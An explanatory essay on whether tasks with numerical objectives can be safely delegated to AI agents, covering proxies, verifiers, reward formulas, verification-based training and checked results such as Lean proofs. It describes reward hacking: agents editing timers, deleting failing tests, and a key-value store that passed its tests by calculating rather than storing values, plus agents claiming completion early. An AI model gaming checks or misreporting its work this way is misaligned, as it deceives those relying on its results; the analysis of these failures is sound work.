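# Whether tasks with clear numerical objectives can be reliably delegated to AI systems

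## What does it mean to give an AI system a numerical objective?

A numerical objective is a goal of raising or lowering a number, such as the running time of a program in seconds, the error of a weather forecast, or the share of scans that a model reads correctly. Engineers have given such objectives to optimisation software for decades. More recently, people have begun to state them in ordinary language to general-purpose AI systems, leave the choice of method to the system, and come back some hours later for the result. Many of them think this is the safest kind of work to delegate, because a computer can easily check the number. A small example shows where problems can still arise.

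A wholesaler runs a program every night that reads the day's sales and works out what to reorder from each supplier. It takes 60 minutes, and the owner asks an agent to make it faster. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. This one can read, change and run the program and see the results. The owner tells it that its score is the running time, the lower the better, and that the program must still pass its test suite. The test suite is a set of automatic checks that each run the program on a known input and compare the output with the right answer.

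*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 32 tasks of this kind, made from scientific software and supercomputing competition problems. The agent gets a working program and eight hours. It may change the algorithm, compiler settings or libraries, as long as the program still does the required computation and produces the same kind of output.

### The words for the parts

The intended goal is what the person who sets the task actually wants. The wholesaler wants tomorrow's orders on her desk earlier, and as good as before. She probably also wants a program that her part-time programmer can still read and that runs on her current computer, though she may never have said so or even thought of it.

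The metric is the number used to score success at the task, which here is the running time. A metric is a proxy if it stands in for the intended goal but matches it imperfectly. Running time is a proxy for getting the orders earlier. If the suppliers' price lists only arrive at five in the morning, a program that finishes at half past one instead of two doesn't get her the orders any sooner. Most metrics are proxies to some degree.

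A verifier is any procedure that checks or scores an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a measurement. The wholesaler's verifiers are a timer and a test suite. A checkable task is one whose results a verifier can score quickly, with few resources and little error.

If the agent can see the tests, it can fit the program to them, and the program may then do well only on those tests. Careful task-setters therefore hold out some tests, which the system can neither see nor query while it works. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the agent can run a public test as often as it likes. This test rebuilds the program, runs it, usually on two inputs, and reports whether the outputs are right and how long the run took, without showing the checking code. After the agent has finished, a private verifier rebuilds the program and runs it on about four inputs, often including some that are larger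 than the public ones or freshly generated. Only the verifier's result counts. In a task that simulates air flowing around a wing, for instance, the private inputs include air speeds and wing angles that are not in the public test.

A benchmark, such as *Accelerate Bench*, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The wholesaler's job is not a benchmark, because she has a single program and no interest in ranking agents, but she faces most of the decisions that a benchmark's makers face. According to *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026), the research standards of ACM SIGSOFT, a professional body for software engineering, require a new benchmark to come with four things: the quality it is meant to measure, the metrics, the measurement procedure and the sample of tasks.

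The choice of metric determines much of what the task is for. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) gives the example of running time, which people use to find the fastest hardware or code, whereas they use accuracy to find good predictions. The measurement procedure matters too. Suppose the wholesaler's clock starts only once the sales data are in memory. An agent can then move half of the calculation into the loading step, which lowers the measured time even though the night's work takes as long as before. Liu and colleagues have to decide what to time for every task. They exclude one-time set-up and building the program, but in a task where the program generates text, they time loading the model, producing the text, saving the program's state and recovering that state in a new process. A version that skips the recovery fails the correctness check and gets no credit for the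 time it saved.

### Objectives and constraints

In the wholesaler's instruction, running time is an objective, so less is always better. Passing the tests is a constraint. The result must pass them, but it gets no extra credit for doing more than that.

Liu and colleagues put both into one formula. Let $B$ be the running time of the original program and $T$ that of the new one, and let $C$ be 1 if the new program passes every correctness check and 0 if it fails any. The reward is

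$$r = C \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right),$$

which is the fraction of the original running time that the agent saved, provided that the program is correct. If the wholesaler's 60 minutes become 30, the agent earns 0.5. Fifteen minutes earn 0.75, and six minutes earn 0.9. A version that finishes in one minute with wrong orders earns 0, exactly as much as a correct version that is no faster than the old one.

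If speed and mistakes are blended into a single score, speed can make up for mistakes. With one point for each minute saved and one point off for each wrong order, a program that saves 50 minutes and gets ten orders wrong beats a program that saves 30 minutes and gets none wrong. The constraint rules out that trade. In some tasks people want such a trade, so a blend of speed, accuracy and energy use makes sense, but somebody has to choose weights that reflect the trades they would actually accept.

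A constraint that a program's results stay correct has to allow some tolerance, because numerical programs rarely reproduce a result to the last digit. An agent scored on speed then has an incentive to give up as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. Constraints can also conflict with the objective or with each other. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software engineering, gives the example of a strict limit on response time and a rule to encrypt every request, with nothing to specify which takes priority. Anything left out of both the objective and the constraints doesn't affect the reward, so the formula above gives the wholesaler's new program the same reward even if it needs four times as much memory.

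### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that the program does not get faster. The agent tries for hours and the job still takes 60 minutes, or every faster version breaks a test. The owner loses the agent's fee and some time, but she can see that the agent failed. Running times vary a little from run to run, however, so a tiny measured improvement may not be real. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write physics simulations for graphics processors, sets its threshold for a speedup at 1.05 times the speed of a reference program, because a figure just above 1 could be noise. An agent that succeeded once also may not succeed again, and researchers measure this consistency separately.

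Tampering is worse because it looks like success. The agent might edit the timer to report five minutes, or delete a test that kept failing. The owner then sees an excellent score but has the same slow program, or a broken one. Tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the intended goal. An obvious precaution is to keep the verifier out of the agent's reach. *Accelerate Bench* uses a private verifier that takes only the submitted files, rebuilds them and checks them with code the agent never had.

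The remaining failure can happen even when the timer is accurate and the agent hasn't altered the tests. The new program is faster and passes the tests, but it is useless to its owner because it lacks something nobody measured. Suppose the old program logged every order, and the wholesaler's accountant has to keep that log for the tax office. Writing the log took time, so the agent removed the code that did it. No test checked for the log, because nobody had imagined a version of the program without one.

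*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which an agent made a key-value store (a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request) roughly six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored anything. The values in the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated the expected values instead of looking them up.

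Two separate mistakes led to that result. Nobody had written down that the store must return whatever values its users put in. This is a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they state. The test data were also more regular than real data would be. This is a model gap, a difference between the conditions the testers assumed and the conditions of actual use. Lorica points out that fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the other. A requirement can also be left out in a more ordinary way. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of an instruction to "put and get values", which omits the requirement that the values survive a crash.

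Most programmers would probably say the database agent cheated, even though it did not touch the timer or the tests. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for making software faster, faces the same difficulty, because a change that sensibly adapts a program to one workload can be a mere shortcut on another. It flags suspicious cases automatically, checks them using hidden tests, logs and the code itself, and leaves the borderline ones to experts. The code alone is therefore not always enough to tell whether an agent used legitimate means, and one also has to know what the program was for.

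That blurs the line between gaming a score and meeting a badly chosen one, but three questions are still worth separating: whether the system reaches the number, whether it does so by legitimate means, and whether the number represents what the person wanted. *GPUPhysBench* scores the first two separately. It reports how many submissions give correct results on public and hidden inputs, then how many of those also pass its audits for cheating, and it credits a speedup only to submissions that pass both. Figures like these cannot settle the third question, because they all measure performance on the task as written.

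Engineers describe this divide as one between verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that the specification meets the needs of the people concerned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific meeting, applies both terms to AI. The wholesaler's test suite does some verification but no validation. If the agent pushes hard to reduce the running time, that number may well become a worse measure of what she needs, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

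### What delegation adds

An agent may be able to speed up the program without being reliable enough for the owner to leave it unsupervised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as giving a system the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that this is more than dividing up work, because authority and responsibility are also transferred and somebody has to answer for the outcome. For the wholesaler, delegation means installing the new program and sending its orders to her suppliers without redoing the agent's work.

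This raises the standard, because an owner who delegates has to live with whichever attempt she gets. In a demonstration of ability, an agent can make ten attempts and an expert can pick out the best. An agent that produces a good program nine times out of ten shows impressive skill, but an owner who cannot recognise a bad program will sometimes install one. She could run the old program beside the new one every night and compare the orders, which would be prudent for a few weeks. But if she has to do this forever, she still spends the 60 minutes.

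How much an error matters depends on factors outside the numerical objective. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, including how easily the outcome can be verified, how serious a failure would be and whether it can be undone. Speeding up the live ordering program involves the same metric and tests as speeding up a copy, but a bad result may bring a lorry full of the wrong goods instead of just wasting an evening.

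### Two claims

People who say that AI can be trusted with measurable goals may mean either of two things:

1. The strong claim is that a person can hand any task with a clear number to an AI system and leave it unsupervised.
2. The weaker claim is that such tasks are where AI is most dependable, given a sound check.

Tomašev and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they write that highly verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, in which the person doesn't have to rely on the good faith of whoever does the work. But a task can have a clear numerical objective without being highly verifiable. The wholesaler's number was clear, for example, but her check could not detect the missing log.

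The weaker claim depends on the exact meaning of "sound". *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a test as sound if every output that passes it also meets the intended goal, and as complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Ordinary software tests can easily be unsound because they try only a limited set of inputs. Sunehag gives the example of a program that passes by storing the right answers to the tested inputs but fails the goal because it returns a wrong answer on another input.

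By these definitions, the success rate on the test minus the success rate on the goal equals the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. Suppose that 80 of 100 attempts pass, but 10 of those 80 do not serve the owner's goal, and 5 of the 20 failures would have. The true number of successes is then 75. If there had been 10 false failures instead of 5, the total would have been correct, but 20 attempts would have been scored wrongly. A sound test has no false passes, so its score can understate success but never overstate it.

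The weaker claim risks being true by definition. If a sound check is one that bad work cannot pass, then whatever passes is good. We would still need to know how often AI systems pass such checks, how they do on work that has none, and how many of the checks people rely on are sound. The strong claim is easier to refute because it covers every task with a clear number, so one well-documented kind of task that goes wrong without supervision is enough. Evidence about AI systems has to be tested against both claims, since some of it will count heavily against the strong one but have little effect on the weaker one.

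## Why does a measurable goal make a task easier for AI?

The best-known argument that AI is most dependable on tasks with a sound check comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts from the fact that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking it takes a minute. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are even harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

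Wei turns this into a "verifier's law" with two parts. One is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The other is a prediction that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
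3. Checking at scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions from worse to better.

The wholesaler's ordering program only partly fits this list. Running time is continuous, and everyone agrees that shorter is better. But a full run takes up to an hour, so a fast check would have to use a small sample of the data. Running several tests at once on one computer would also slow each of them down and make the timings unreliable. The fourth property is her biggest problem, because a program that no longer kept the tax log still passed her tests.

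Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check before anyone starts solving it. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for a programming problem. He is probably too optimistic when he says that any layperson can quickly check a website like Instagram. Somebody clicking around the site can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

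His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and wouldn't show whether AI had improved just as much on those. The word "proportional" also shouldn't be taken literally, since verifiability has no unit.

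Wei's prediction also depends on what "possible to solve" means. For example, a computer can check the proposed prime factors of a thousand-digit number almost instantly, with no noise or room for disagreement, but nobody has published a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. If "possible" means possible in principle, factoring counts, because trying every candidate would eventually work, and Wei is then predicting that AI will do something for which there may be no feasible method. If it means possible in practice for AI, the prediction can't be wrong, because any task that AI fails at would count as impossible. Wei needs a meaning between these two, and the way AI is trained suggests one.

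### Training on a verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries tasks and gets a reward based on a verifier's score. The training program then adjusts the model to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to do the task.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The model answered each question 16 times. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming problems, it ran the code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

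The rule that turns these rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), first appeared in an earlier DeepSeek paper. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

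where the standard deviation in the denominator measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, by amounts that depend on the advantage. Guo and colleagues also limit how much a single update can change the model.

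Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if the model reached the right answer through two mistakes that cancelled out, training reinforces the mistakes too. A rare success also gets a larger advantage, about +2.65 if it is the only right answer out of eight. The textbook calls this a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong.

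If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the question, even though the verifier scored all eight answers correctly. It also learns nothing if all eight answers are right, but then there was little left to learn.

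*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model gets a question right with probability $p$, that chance is

$$1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G.$$

With eight answers and a success rate of 50%, the group contains both correct and incorrect answers more than 99% of the time. That figure falls to about 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to below 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. So for this kind of training, "possible to solve" means roughly that the current model already succeeds now and then. If a task is far beyond the model, even a perfect verifier is almost useless for training.

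Developers can work around this, though. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that a group of attempts carries no signal if all of them fail, and argues that a curriculum can bring a task at the edge of the model's ability within reach, so that some attempts succeed and learning can start. Developers can also give partial credit, which relies on Wei's fifth property. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares several generations of models on reproducing an experiment in code. Almost every attempt failed outright until GPT-5, so a pass-or-fail score would have suggested that the ability appeared suddenly. But models had been meeting more of the task's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. Once they were producing partial solutions, a score with 14 steps could have begun to separate better attempts from worse ones, well before any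 passed.

R1-Zero started from a model that could already solve some problems. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, it answered 15.6% of the questions correctly at the start of training and 77.9% later in training. Training used 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If checking each answer took ten minutes, one computer would need about a century to check them all, and a thousand computers would need 37 days. This is why Wei asks for checks that are both fast and scalable. Guo and colleagues did little large-scale training on software engineering because testing software took so long, and their later model, R1, wasn't much better at it than the model they had started from.

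The formula produces advantages whether or not the verifier is accurate. In one experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a coin flip replaces the checker, and the resulting positive and negative advantages have nothing to do with which answers were correct. A consistently wrong check is worse, because the model can learn to exploit the error. Guo and colleagues scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a second neural network because they had found the network easier to exploit. They expect that reinforcement learning could eventually solve any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, however complex it is for humans, which is close to Wei's law. They make an exception for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

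### Guess, score, keep the best

A verifier is also useful without further training. To solve a single problem, a person can have a trained model propose solutions, score them with the verifier, and ask the model for variations on the best ones. Wei notes that this amounts to overfitting to one problem, which would ruin an ordinary machine-learning experiment but is fine here because the solution only has to work on that problem.

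The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how it works:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and gives it a score.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
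3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The better ones join the pool from which the language model gets its next examples, and the cycle starts again.

In mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution rather than construct one directly. Each program had a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a search program that tries millions of candidates cheaply.

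They also saw how much the form of the score matters. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which each touches all the others. If the score only counted the cylinders that touch, two that nearly touched would earn no more than two that were far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders produced better results, and did so faster.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has produced results in both the company's own operations and mathematics. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It sped up an important calculation in training the Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched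 the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses in other fields. The system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem in running electricity grids, it helped another AI model find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It also made a logistics company's routes 10.4% more efficient than the previous ones, which were already heavily optimised. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, since updated). The company chose which successes to report, so they don't show how often such projects fail. The mathematical paper gives a better idea of this, because it covers all 67 problems attempted, including those on which AlphaEvolve fell short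 of earlier results.

Users still contributed a lot. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one case they were looking for small sets of points with a certain property in a plane of $q^2$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. Then they told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, and it eventually found several such sets. Being told that the problem was "possible to solve" helped a lot, but nobody can give that hint for a truly open problem. They also judged that AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight, although that judgment applies to one system in 2025.

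The evolutionary machinery may not be the main reason for these results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares it with much simpler methods. In one, the language model writes one attempt after another and can see its earlier attempts. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve itself on four of nine, probably at lower cost.

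*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each with 100 rounds of changes. Most rounds contributed nothing to the best program. The chain of changes leading to it from the starting program was typically only four to six steps long, and about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same chain. The researchers also took 15 mathematical programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with an ordinary optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases this did at least as well as the full run. Such wasteful search can still succeed because each bad guess takes so little effort to test, which depends more on the evaluator than on any clever search method. I think this supports Wei's view better than AlphaEvolve's list of records does.

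### The loop at its simplest

*autoresearch* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a minimal example. An agent gets the code that trains a small language model and may edit only one file, which doesn't contain the evaluation. It makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks a single number that measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent keeps the change if the number improves and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

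*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy concluded that agents can do this for any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Critics replied that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically try out designs and settings for AI models. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from previous experiments.

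Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They gave nine methods 24 hours of computing each and repeated every run three times. Lower scores are better, and all methods started at about 0.991. When the methods could adjust only 14 numerical or categorical settings, an agent like Karpathy's reached 0.9904, which was worse than random guessing at 0.9873. A classical optimiser reached 0.9768. Agents that could rewrite the code did better, and one using Claude Opus 4.6, among the strongest models at the time, almost matched the classical optimiser at 0.9770. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which the same model could override some of a classical optimiser's proposals.

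A measurable goal makes a task easier for almost any optimiser, and a language model may add little if the task is only to adjust some settings. It is more useful when the task involves writing the thing that gets scored. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents started from an empty program and wrote code to match recordings of Quran recitation to the text. The best program did about ten times better on held-out data than one that engineers had refined by hand for months, and it replaced theirs in the live product.

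### Why easy checking helps twice

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two advantages of easily checked tasks in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. A company can train its models on similar tasks, and the finished agent can keep checking its own work when it does a new one. Greenblatt thinks he had underrated their combined effect. An agent can write a test suite at the start, then spend an enormous amount of effort improving its program against it. It will still make silly mistakes, but most of them cause tests to fail, so the agent can find and fix them.

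Repairing mistakes could let an agent complete much longer tasks. In a hypothetical case, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step has about an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If its tests catch nine out of ten of those mistakes in time to fix them, it has an even chance of getting through about 690. All the remaining risk comes from mistakes that the tests miss. The benefit therefore depends on how good the tests are, and here the agent may have written them itself. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests.

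He believes that the agent's ability to check its own work makes the biggest difference. If a company can score a task during training but the agent can't check its work along the way, it seems to him that the agent performs much more as it does on hard-to-check tasks. Holding out tests therefore has a drawback, because the agent can't fix failures it doesn't see. A mix of public and private tests, as in *Accelerate Bench*, is a reasonable compromise.

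Greenblatt tried this on two very large software projects that he thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents then did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each project. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. This is one experienced user's testimony more than a measurement, because he doesn't name the programs and the estimates of human time are his own.

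He used this and similar demonstrations to estimate the agents' time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured in skilled human working time, for an AI system to succeed at a given rate. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he put the horizon as of March 2026 between a month and several years at a 50% success rate, and much lower at 90%. The 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as the one for tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, while he had expected it to be about four times as long. He attributes most of the gap to the kind of task, including how easily an agent can check its work and improve it in small steps.

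The agents' judgement was much less impressive. They chose poor priorities, tended to say they were finished before trying the harder improvements, and needed reminders to clean up their code even though the instructions already told them to. Their code was poor, though Greenblatt thinks methods he developed later would have made most of it acceptable. He also gave the agents a research task, to improve something in AI development that experts had already optimised well. They made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress on it. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small tweaks. They could measure whether a tweak had helped, but this did little to help them work out what else to try.

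## What have AI systems achieved where results can be checked?

Many of the most striking AI results of 2026 are mathematical proofs that a computer has checked. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, from theorems already proved, or from a few axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many drafts failed before it.

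This guarantee applies to the theorem as written in the code, so somebody still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. It also depends on Lean working properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a bogus proof through. Lean can work out the value of an expression by following the definitions or by running faster compiled code. For one obscure function that cuts pieces out of a text, the first method returned an empty text and the second returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on an extra axiom that allows results from compiled code to be accepted without proof. Lean lists a proof's axioms on request, so anyone who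 checked the list would have seen it. The developers finished fixing the bug five days after it was reported.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is greater than 2. It was already known to be true, because Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The task was to write a proof in Lean, including all the steps that human readers fill in for themselves. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has led a project to do this since 2024, with funding until 2029.

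According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the library of Lean proofs it builds on. Anthropic puts the agents' output at about six billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text the agents read.

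People contributed very little mathematics during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents which part to do first. But the agents were following a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, and they adapted some files from the Imperial project. They also needed a good way to work together, since in earlier attempts they had lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

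On this platform, an agent could prove a statement by assuming simpler ones, which other agents then had to prove. A false statement has no valid proof, so agents could waste days on it and on everything that depended on it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

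Prove2Me had checked each piece separately, so the team recompiled every piece and then built the whole proof as a single project. Another program confirmed that the theorem matched a reference version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick Trail of Bits found. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

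The proof is correct, but mathematicians may want more than correctness. Buzzard said it showed that machine-written proofs are now robust enough for others to build on. Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, was less favourable. The proof is hard to read, and it covers only special cases of several famous theorems that mathematicians would want in full. About two in five theorem statements in its files are word-for-word repeats. Moving it to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the proof files. The agents fully met their objective, which did not require the proof to be readable, general, free of repetition or easy to update.

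### Two discoveries about computation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given $n$ variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the problem is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that even the best method needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some constant $\delta > 0$.

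In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis by their internal models. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm eventually grows more slowly than $2^{\delta n}$, however small $\delta$ is, as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ does. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is generally harder than finding one. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that the model produced the refutation on 16 October and that the Lean check was finished the next day. Claude found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result gives a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

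Most of the human work came afterwards. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before its release. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Impagliazzo, one of those experts, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, which is often more valuable than the solution. The refutation matters a great deal to theorists because, by Anthropic's estimate, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. But neither company's algorithm helps solve these problems faster in practice.

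The November result on matrix multiplication is also theoretical. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

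OpenAI's model found that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. In October, it showed that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to this exponent, and the paper published on 24 November proves that they can't go below it. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, even if additions aren't counted. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, the ordinary method takes a trillion operations, while an exponent of 9/4 gives a billion. According to a statement quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026), the model had been working on the lower limit since the October release, or for about seven weeks.

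The proof shows that a faster method would let us compress networks that look for duplicates in lists further than is mathematically possible. The Lean version covers only methods that don't use division, but Strassen showed in the 1970s that division can't improve the exponent for the usual number systems. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the true exponent is 2. Sun can be right only if the formal statement or Lean itself contains a mistake.

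Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found that an intermediate step in the long and difficult manuscript also gives a new lower limit on the number of logic gates needed to find duplicates in a list. Researchers had been stuck on limits of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. Lean could check whether the proof worked, but people had to recognise which parts were important.

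### Checking by multiplication

Factoring is even easier to check. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find them. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record had stood since 2020. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives the larger of the two primes. Anyone can divide RSA-260 by it and see that there is no remainder.

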